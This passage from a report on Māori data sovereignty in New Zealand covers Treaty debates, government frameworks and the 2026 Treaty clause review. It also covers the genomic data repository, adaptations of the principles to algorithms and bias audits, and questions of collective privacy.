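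The Department of Internal Affairs worked with the Data Iwi Leaders Group on Treaty advice for the government's "cloud first" policy, which has agencies favour online computing services over their own machines. More than 70 Māori, Crown and industry participants contributed. MFAT welcomed plans by Amazon, Microsoft and Google for data centres in New Zealand, and Amazon and Microsoft have since opened theirs. These centres make clause 1.2's location requirement much easier to meet, though American law still applies to the data they hold.

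### The case for equal rights

The network's claim would be undercut by a rival reading of the Treaty, in which it established one government and gave everyone the same rights, so no group should have special authority over public records. The ACT party, a member of the governing coalition, put this view forward in the Treaty Principles Bill, which Parliament defeated by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025. The bill, which was not about data, would have defined the principles of the Treaty for interpreting other laws. Those principles were that Parliament has full power to legislate, that everyone is equal before the law, and that hapū and iwi have rights that differ from other people's only where those rights were agreed in a settlement of historical claims.

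The case against the Treaty claim has some support in the Treaty's English and Māori texts. Both versions of article 3 give Māori the rights of British subjects, and in the English article 1 the chiefs cede sovereignty. The Māori article 2 makes its promise to the chiefs, the hapū and "all the people of New Zealand", which ACT has read as including everybody. The chiefs of 1840 also did not possess the tax and hospital records that the state later created.

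This argument is most persuasive when applied to an individual. Suppose a Māori patient and a Pākehā (European New Zealander) patient give a hospital the same information for the same purpose. If an iwi committee can stop researchers using only the first patient's record, a patient's ancestry determines who has a say over their record. The Māori patient may have no contact with the iwi and no vote on its committee, but can vote for the Parliament that the health minister answers to.

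The textual points have good replies. Article 2 in English is a promise to the "Chiefs and Tribes of New Zealand" and their families and individuals, which makes ACT's reading of "all the people" unlikely. A Treaty that guaranteed only equal citizenship would have had little need for a separate article about chiefly authority. Equal privacy rights for individuals also do not protect an iwi from harmful statistics about it as a group.

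The patient's objection is harder to answer because clause 3.1 calls for a balance, but the brief gives the patient no way to challenge the balance someone else strikes. The bill's defeat neither resolved this problem nor established Māori authority over data.

### Guidance for agencies

Government bodies have adopted the network's vocabulary more readily than they have shared control. The Tertiary Education Commission, which funds universities and polytechnics, has reprinted the six principles. Universities can use the reprint as guidance, but it gives Māori no decision-making power and no right to be consulted.

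Stats NZ's Ngā Tikanga Paihere (2020), a framework for the culturally appropriate use of data in the IDI, has more practical effect. Brown and colleagues list it among the frameworks developed from Māori data sovereignty principles. Researchers use it to consider whether they have suitable skills and relationships with the communities they study, whether their purpose is clear, and how the benefits compare with the risks. This can expose a poorly planned project, but Stats NZ still decides who may use the data. The framework is guidance, and under it Māori have a say only if a researcher or the agency chooses to consult them.

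The Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand (2020) is a voluntary commitment by government agencies on how they use algorithms. Signatories undertake to embed a Māori perspective, but the charter sets Māori data sovereignty aside as one of several matters that "are complex and require separate consideration". West, of the network's working group, and colleagues argued that same year that Māori data sovereignty should be integral to developing algorithms. An agency has to use families' records to score them for risk, so it cannot leave the question of who controls those records until later.

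Brown and colleagues add that the charter gives Māori no right to take part in developing algorithms and has no provisions to protect taonga. According to MFAT, an independent review in December 2021 found that agencies had made good progress in listing their algorithms and rating the risks, but that limited expertise inside and outside government was holding back efforts to embed a Māori perspective. The charter therefore gives Māori guidance about how agencies ought to behave and leaves consultation to each agency.

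### Section 14 and the Treaty clause review

The Data and Statistics Act 2022 goes further because it is law. It replaced the Statistics Act 1975, which did not mention the Treaty. Section 14 acknowledges the Crown's responsibility to give effect to the Treaty's principles, recognises Māori interests in data and provides for the Government Statistician to engage with Māori. Māori gain a right to be consulted, but the Statistician can proceed despite their objections.

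Even this provision was under threat in 2026. The Lawyer Mag's *Waitangi Tribunal report flags violations of Treaty/Tiriti principles* reports that Cabinet agreed in February to amend Treaty provisions in 18 statutes. Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects tribunal call to halt treaty clause review* (2026) lists the Data and Statistics Act and the Digital Identity Services Trust Framework Act 2023 among the laws under review. The review is meant to standardise, repeal or weaken such clauses.

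The Prime Minister, Christopher Luxon, said the reforms were meant to make the Crown's obligations clear and certain. In a report released on 31 July, the Tribunal rejected that justification. It found that Cabinet had decided without consulting Māori and had largely disregarded officials' advice, and it warned of "a significant constitutional regression". It recommended that the government pause the reforms and repeal no Treaty provisions. The government refused, and David Seymour, ACT's leader, said policy was for the elected government to decide, not the Tribunal.

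Te Ao Māori News reported that the reforms would not pass before the November election and that Labour had promised to abandon them. In September, *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash* (Tukaki, 2026) reported three new bills aimed at Treaty references. If Parliament repealed section 14, Māori would lose a statutory basis for insisting that Stats NZ consult them.

### Agreements with iwi leaders

Stats NZ has made a closer commitment to iwi leaders than to the network. In October 2019 it signed a Mana Ōrite ("equal standing") agreement with the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which has authority to represent the National Iwi Chairs Forum on data. Stats NZ and the iwi leaders agree on a joint work programme each year, but the agreement does not transfer control of Stats NZ's datasets.

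The Department of Internal Affairs signed a similar agreement with the group in 2021. MFAT describes this agreement as not legally binding, although each party commits to giving the other's explanations equal weight. Four of the network's members, writing about the end of the traditional census, doubted the government would honour the Stats NZ agreement.

The most ambitious product of the Stats NZ agreement is the Māori Data Governance Model. A joint Māori and government group worked on its design from late 2020. The Māori side drafted the model, while officials examined how agencies governed data and what would make change difficult. Te Kāhui Raraunga published it for the iwi leaders in 2023.

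The model is meant for the whole public service. Its eight *pou* (pillars) cover workforce, infrastructure, collection, protection, access, use, quality and classification. It gives agencies much more detail than the sixteen clauses do. Kukutai, one of the network's founders, was the model's lead author, and Brown and colleagues describe it as building on the network's concepts.

If agencies adopted the model fully, Māori would share in decisions about data at every stage from collection to reuse. No law requires agencies to adopt it, and the government did not take it up when it announced its August 2026 data plan. For now it serves as a detailed proposal for Māori and guidance for agencies.

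Te Kāhui Raraunga has more control over Te Whata, its own website, where iwi can find statistics about their people. It can present the figures in ways that are useful to iwi, in line with clause 1.3. But many of those figures come from the census, so their quality still depends on how the Crown chooses to count people.

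## How researchers and data practitioners have applied the principles

Universities hold Māori data too, in interview recordings, health surveys and field measurements. The University of Auckland lists the network's six principles for its staff and encourages them to consider Māori data sovereignty in grant and ethics applications and whenever they handle data. The university encourages this rather than making it a condition of approval, and leaves researchers to judge what considering the principles involves.

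In its 2021 strategic plan, the university also said it aspired to become "a Māori data sovereignty organisation". According to *Elevating research data management maturity at Waipapa Taumata Rau*, a talk by its staff, it has since issued a policy on managing research data and appointed a Māori research lead to guide the work. These changes are documented, but they do not show that any iwi has gained a say over a dataset. The aspiration is also easy to misread as meaning that the university could itself hold sovereignty over Māori data. In *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, Brown, West and colleagues (2026) hold that this sovereignty belongs exclusively to Māori, and that institutions can support it but never claim to possess it.

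### Finding the data first

Brown, West and colleagues argue that New Zealand's universities cannot track the Māori data they hold and so "have no idea what data they have". Without a list of its Māori datasets, a university cannot ask permission to reuse them, and hapū cannot request the return of recordings they do not know exist.

They cite no survey of universities for this claim, but other evidence makes it plausible. *Making research data count* describes the first national estimate of research data, 45 petabytes (45 million gigabytes) in December 2022, and notes that institutions do not report how much data they hold or what it is like. Sterling, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *The Research Data Landscape in Aotearoa New Zealand*, reviewed how the country manages research data. According to Brown, West and colleagues, the review found that data about Māori often failed to meet the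 requirements of Māori data sovereignty frameworks.

Their remedy has three elements, which they match to the network's principles:

| Element | Principles | What a university would do |
|---|---|---|
| Findability | Whakapapa, rangatiratanga, kaitiakitanga | Record where data came from, who has authority over it and how others may use it |
| Governance | Rangatiratanga, kotahitanga, manaakitanga, kaitiakitanga | Give Māori collectives a defined role in decisions on access and reuse |
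| Community engagement | Whanaungatanga, kotahitanga, manaakitanga, rangatiratanga | Work with communities from the research question to the interpretation of results |

Each element depends on the others. A committee cannot govern a dataset it does not know about, and a catalogue does not give Māori more control over data unless someone is required to act on their wishes.

The paper is conceptual. Brown, West and colleagues did not test the three elements at any university or estimate the cost of cataloguing decades of old projects. They also vary in how much authority they claim for Māori. They define Māori research data sovereignty as an inherent right to exercise authority, but they also want decisions made "in conjunction with Māori". A joint committee would satisfy that wording, whereas Clause 1.1 claims a right to control.

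### Open data and the genomic repository

Wilkinson and colleagues published the FAIR principles in 2016 to keep research data useful after a project ends. FAIR data is findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other datasets) and reusable. It does not have to be open, as long as the conditions of access are clear. A survey of Māori families could be well labelled and have a permanent address, and so be FAIR, even if nobody had asked Māori about its reuse. The CARE principles, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, address that omission. They are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

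The CARE principles cover Indigenous peoples everywhere. Two of their headings closely match kotahitanga and rangatiratanga, but Te Mana Raraunga's clauses are more specific about matters such as tikanga and storing data in New Zealand. West reports that UNESCO's recommendation on open science refers to CARE, and that the World Economic Forum's framework on data equity builds on both sets of principles. These citations show that the ideas have spread, though not that anyone has given up control of data.

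The Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository holds non-human genetic data from New Zealand's plants, animals and environmental samples. Te Aika, Liggins and colleagues (2023), in *Aotearoa genomic data repository*, explain that its builders regard all living species as taonga. They therefore extend the guardianship that iwi and hapū hold over a species to its genetic data, which changes who makes decisions about that data.

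Many journals require scientists to deposit such data in large archives from which anyone can download it. The New Zealand repository lets anyone search its catalogue but restricts access to the files. A dataset can still have the permanent identifier that most journals want. To download the data, a researcher must describe the project, its benefits and risks for Māori, and any commercial interest. Staff check that the application is complete and pass it to the kaitiaki for that dataset, who decide. A typical approval lasts 12 months and forbids sharing the data. The researcher must offer the kaitiaki a part in any commercial opportunity and delete every copy of the data when the approval ends.

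In about eighteen months of operation, the repository took in 28 projects and received 15 requests for data. Kaitiaki approved eight, rejected four and were still considering three. The four rejected applicants had not adequately explained how they would use the data, even after being prompted. These few cases suggest that Māori control does not shut researchers out, contrary to what an advocate of open science might expect.

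In 2019, scientists at a government research institute published the genome of mānuka, the plant whose nectar makes mānuka honey. They used samples from the territory of the iwi Rangitāne o Manawatū and consulted the iwi only afterwards. The consultation led to a consensus that the sequence should not be freely available, and a contact for Rangitāne now gives a decision on each request for access. The Department of Conservation and the iwi Ngāi Tahu jointly manage applications for data on the kākāpō, a critically endangered parrot.

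Te Aika and colleagues hold that Māori advice to non-Māori decision-makers does not count as Māori decision-making. The mānuka arrangement meets that standard more clearly than the kākāpō one, and an agency that only consults Māori does not meet it.

The arrangement has weaknesses. Kaitiaki assess requests unpaid, whereas universities generally absorb the cost of their own data access committees. Te Aika and colleagues warned that this burden could discourage groups from taking part, and suggested fees, payments from research institutions or government money. The researcher who submits a dataset also names its kaitiaki, so a mistake could give the decision to the wrong group. Iwi can control access and still depend on the Crown for infrastructure. The repository's government funding ran only to late 2024, and the Crown-owned company REANNZ absorbed NeSI, which supplied the repository's storage,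 in July 2025, according to NeSI's *Learning more about the volume and value of Aotearoa's research data*.

### Rewriting the clauses for algorithms

In 2024, Brown and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm is one use of data, so the network's principles should govern algorithms too. They use "algorithm" to mean a whole system, including the people who commission it and the decisions that others make with its results. They define *Māori algorithmic sovereignty* as the idea that Māori laws and governance should apply to any algorithm that uses Māori data or is applied to Māori people or environments. Under the second condition, a diagnostic tool developed entirely from American records would come under Māori governance once a New Zealand hospital used it on Māori patients.

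They kept the six titles but turned sixteen clauses into eighteen, after workshops and two Indigenous conferences. The main changes are these:

| 2018 clause | 2024 clause | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Context (2.1) | Transparency | Disclose who is involved, their motives, the data and the outputs before use |
| Disaggregation (2.2) | Data relationship | Make clear how the system uses Māori data |
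| Future use (2.3) | Sustainability | Show long-term benefits to Māori, including environmental ones |
| Indigenous connections (4.3) | Solidarity | Also support work with other groups that face discrimination from algorithms |
| None | Redress | Let Māori challenge an outcome, and set up a way to do so during development |
| None | Privacy | Consider both individual and collective privacy |

The redress clause responds to the brief's lack of a complaints procedure, but it leaves each developer to decide who hears a challenge.

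Two further changes affect the balance between individuals and groups. Clause 3.1 allows collective rights to prevail in some contexts, while its 2024 counterpart calls only for balance. The new consent clause, however, gives groups more power. The network did not specify who must consent, but Brown and colleagues require consent from any Māori community to which an algorithm is applied, for both its development and its use. They also dropped the milder sentence about "less defined types of consent". Read literally, the new clause means every Māori community would have to agree to a nationwide system for assessing benefit claims. Brown and colleagues do not explain what should happen if some refuse.

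### Testing a biased system

Brown and colleagues also propose a three-step method for repairing an algorithm that produces biased results for Māori. They look for "colonising bias", meaning prejudice or injustice that results from colonisation and leaves an Indigenous group worse off. This bias could arise if a hospital ranked patients for surgery partly by how many specialists they had seen, and doctors referred Māori patients to specialists less often.

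The assessors first divide the system into components, such as its motives, design, inputs, outputs and maintenance, and measure the bias. At the hospital, they would compare the rankings of Māori and non-Māori patients who are equally ill. They then use the principles to write questions about each component. For example, they ask what control Māori have at each stage (rangatiratanga) and whether anyone has used the system on Indigenous communities before (whakapapa). Questions about the inputs should reveal that specialist visits are a poor measure of need. Once the hospital has changed the ranking, the assessors measure the bias again and compare the two versions.

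The team had previously tried a more fixed set of questions based on the network's original principles. The questions worked well for some algorithms but were much harder to use on others, and the team sometimes could not readily tell how the principles applied. This criticism is useful because the team supported the principles and had tried to use them.

The first step depends on good ethnicity data, which health agencies often lack. In *Towards Effective Māori Health Monitoring*, McLeod, Curtis and colleagues (2026) report that when auditors ask patients their ethnicity afresh, they consistently find many more Māori than the same clinic's records show. A hospital with such records could underestimate its bias or miss it. The disaggregation clause that Brown and colleagues replaced therefore still matters for algorithms. Their new clause preserves it only by requiring developers to uphold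 the original principles.

The method also starts from evidence of bias, so it would not lead to a review of an algorithm that treated Māori fairly but that Māori had no part in designing, even though such an algorithm would conflict with the first principle. Brown and colleagues accept that repairing existing systems is only an incremental step, and would prefer developers to build new ones based on tikanga.

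### Guidelines and assessments

O'Neale, Wilson and colleagues (2025) wrote *Ten simple guidelines for decolonising algorithmic systems* for developers because they saw an urgent need to connect high-level principles with implementation. Much of their advice is good engineering practice, such as documenting code, stating assumptions, writing tests and tracking reported faults. They link these habits to the principles. For example, a shared code repository records who contributed to a program and how it changed, and they call this record a "technological whakapapa".

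The principles also conflict with the open-source custom of publishing code for anyone to reuse. O'Neale and colleagues tell open-source developers not to expect Indigenous developers to donate their work. A community that contributed data or design may want to restrict who uses the result. O'Neale and colleagues give the example of the Kaitiakitanga Licence of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster.

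O'Neale and colleagues assume that organisations will continue to commission algorithms, and they leave aside whether a particular one should exist. But the 2024 consent clause matters most to that question, because a community that cannot refuse a system has not consented to it. The researchers also concede that a developer probably cannot engage meaningfully with every interested group, and suggest starting with the people the system will affect.

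There is less evidence from real systems. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Assessing Indigenous Sovereignty in Operationalized Algorithmic Systems*, Brown, Rickus-Graham and Ritchie promised results from government algorithms in current use but named no system and gave no findings. West describes a more informative test by Sterling and colleagues, who audited NZ COVID Tracer, the government's pandemic contact-tracing app, against 24 criteria they derived from the Māori Data Governance Model. They judged that the app met seven, partly met eight and failed nine. The audit shows that assessors can turn Māori data governance into specific criteria for assessing a system. However, it tested the app against the model's more detailed requirements, not against Te Mana Raraunga's clauses or the algorithmic ones.

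Lilley, Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Māori data sovereignty*, interviewed data experts about practice in public and private organisations. The researchers identified four themes: relationships of trust (whanaungatanga), self-determination (rangatiratanga), collective work (kotahitanga), and learning and building skills (akoranga). The first three are among the network's six principles, and akoranga overlaps with clause 4.2 on a Māori data workforce. The researchers found growing recognition of Māori data sovereignty, but also continuing imbalances of power and a need for more education. Their interviews record experts' views and cannot establish how many organisations have changed a decision because of the principles. West expects organisations' commitments to remain symbolic unless standards become mandatory and Māori have a place in governance.

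### Iwi, hapū or Māori as a whole

The network's brief assigns most decisions to "Māori". The builders of the genomic repository had to specify more precisely who decides, because somebody has to reply to each request. Te Aika and colleagues point out that Māori live in many regions and are not a single political bloc. They look for the iwi or hapū with authority over the place or species concerned, and descent determines who may speak for it.

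Clark, Kukutai and colleagues (2025), in *The Māori Data Privacy Framework*, argue that work on Māori and iwi data has paid little attention to hapū, although hapū are the main groups connecting people to land. They examined this with Ngāti Tiipa, one of 33 iwi and hapū in the Waikato confederation. Ngāti Tiipa's researchers have been building a digital *pātaka* (storehouse) of genealogy, land records and oral history since 2018, focusing on ancestors born between 1750 and 1900.

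Ngāti Tiipa treats this material as a taonga that belongs to the collective. In May 2024 a hapū meeting decided to reconvene its *rūnanga* (council), which first met in 1862, as the umbrella authority over the hapū's collective rights. The hapū can therefore specify who makes decisions about the material, which the brief cannot do. Much of the material came from public archives, newspapers and Māori Land Court minute books, so the hapū governs its own collection, but other people can still consult the originals.

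Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on workshops by the technologist Amber Craig, who uses Te Mana Raraunga's principles and a hapū strategy for knowledge. People at Papawai Marae in Wairarapa are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land.

Local authority suits genealogies and plant samples because they can be traced to a group or place. It is harder to apply to a national algorithm or the census. Stats NZ could not negotiate a separate questionnaire with every hapū, and Māori who do not know their hapū would have nobody to represent them. Some families also belong to more than one Indigenous people, and Smith and Paranihi-Anae (2025), in *Intersecting Whakapapa*, call for rethinking data sovereignty for those who are both Māori and Pacific. Who holds authority probably has to depend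 on the dataset, with hapū or iwi deciding about their own knowledge and a body with a mandate from many iwi negotiating over national records.

### Collective privacy and a law for individuals

The Privacy Act 2020 protects information about identifiable living individuals. Most of the people in Ngāti Tiipa's genealogies are dead, but their descendants still have an interest in what others can learn about them. Research on the genealogies has sometimes revealed trauma, often through relationships between close kin.

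Clark and colleagues used the Ngāti Tiipa collection to try out a privacy framework based on four concepts: mana, tapu, *mauri* (life force) and *hau* (vital essence). Some of the framework's designers and the hapū's own researchers worked together through questions about the data, the hapū and the framework. This helped them separate collective data, such as genealogies, from contact details and health records, which they considered to be under the individual's authority.

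Privacy within the hapū also needs attention. Ngāti Tiipa plans to put much of the collection behind a login for verified descendants and is working out how to show people only their own direct line. The exercise led the researchers to consider how each whānau could decide on access to its own information. A single collective decision may not stop relatives from seeing information that a family wants to keep private.

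The assessors recommended adding whanaungatanga, one of the network's six principles, to the framework, along with practical examples and tips for getting started. The trial gives limited evidence of how well a newcomer could use the framework, because the designers helped assess it and Ngāti Tiipa already had seven years' experience. Clark and colleagues still expect the framework to help start discussion in other hapū.

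O'Neale and colleagues note that summary figures can still compromise collective privacy, and that too much aggregation makes the results less useful to the communities they could help. In the list of Indigenous data rights that West reproduces, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance defines privacy as protecting collective identities and interests from "undue attention", which includes being able to ask for data to be left out or erased.

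Such a power could also harm Māori. McLeod and colleagues, who ground their work in Māori data sovereignty, find that some Māori reject statistics comparing them with Pākehā, often because others have used such figures against them. They argue that the harm comes from how people frame the results, and that comparisons show whether the health system is meeting Māori rights. For example, Māori and Pacific peoples had a higher proportion of their bowel cancers diagnosed at younger ages. That evidence persuaded officials to extend screening to younger people in both groups, though the government later withdrew the funding. If an iwi could suppress unflattering health figures, its members might lose evidence they need to get treatment.

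One advantage of individual privacy rights is that a person can complain without first establishing who speaks for a group. A collective right would need a recognised body to exercise it and a way for dissenting members to object. Ngāti Tiipa has chosen its body, but Māori as a whole have no equivalent. The redress clause that Brown and colleagues added could help dissenters if it covered decisions by Māori authorities as well as those by developers.

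The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, has shown some sympathy for the Māori case. In July, Tukaki's *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (2026) reported that Webster wanted privacy protection to go together with recognition of Māori perspectives on data. In November, Webster called for a modernised Privacy Act in *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (Privacy Commissioner, 2026), citing public support for large fines, privacy audits and smaller penalties. Those powers would help enforce agencies' existing duties to individuals, but they would not give a hapū grounds to complain about damaging statistics that identify none of its members.
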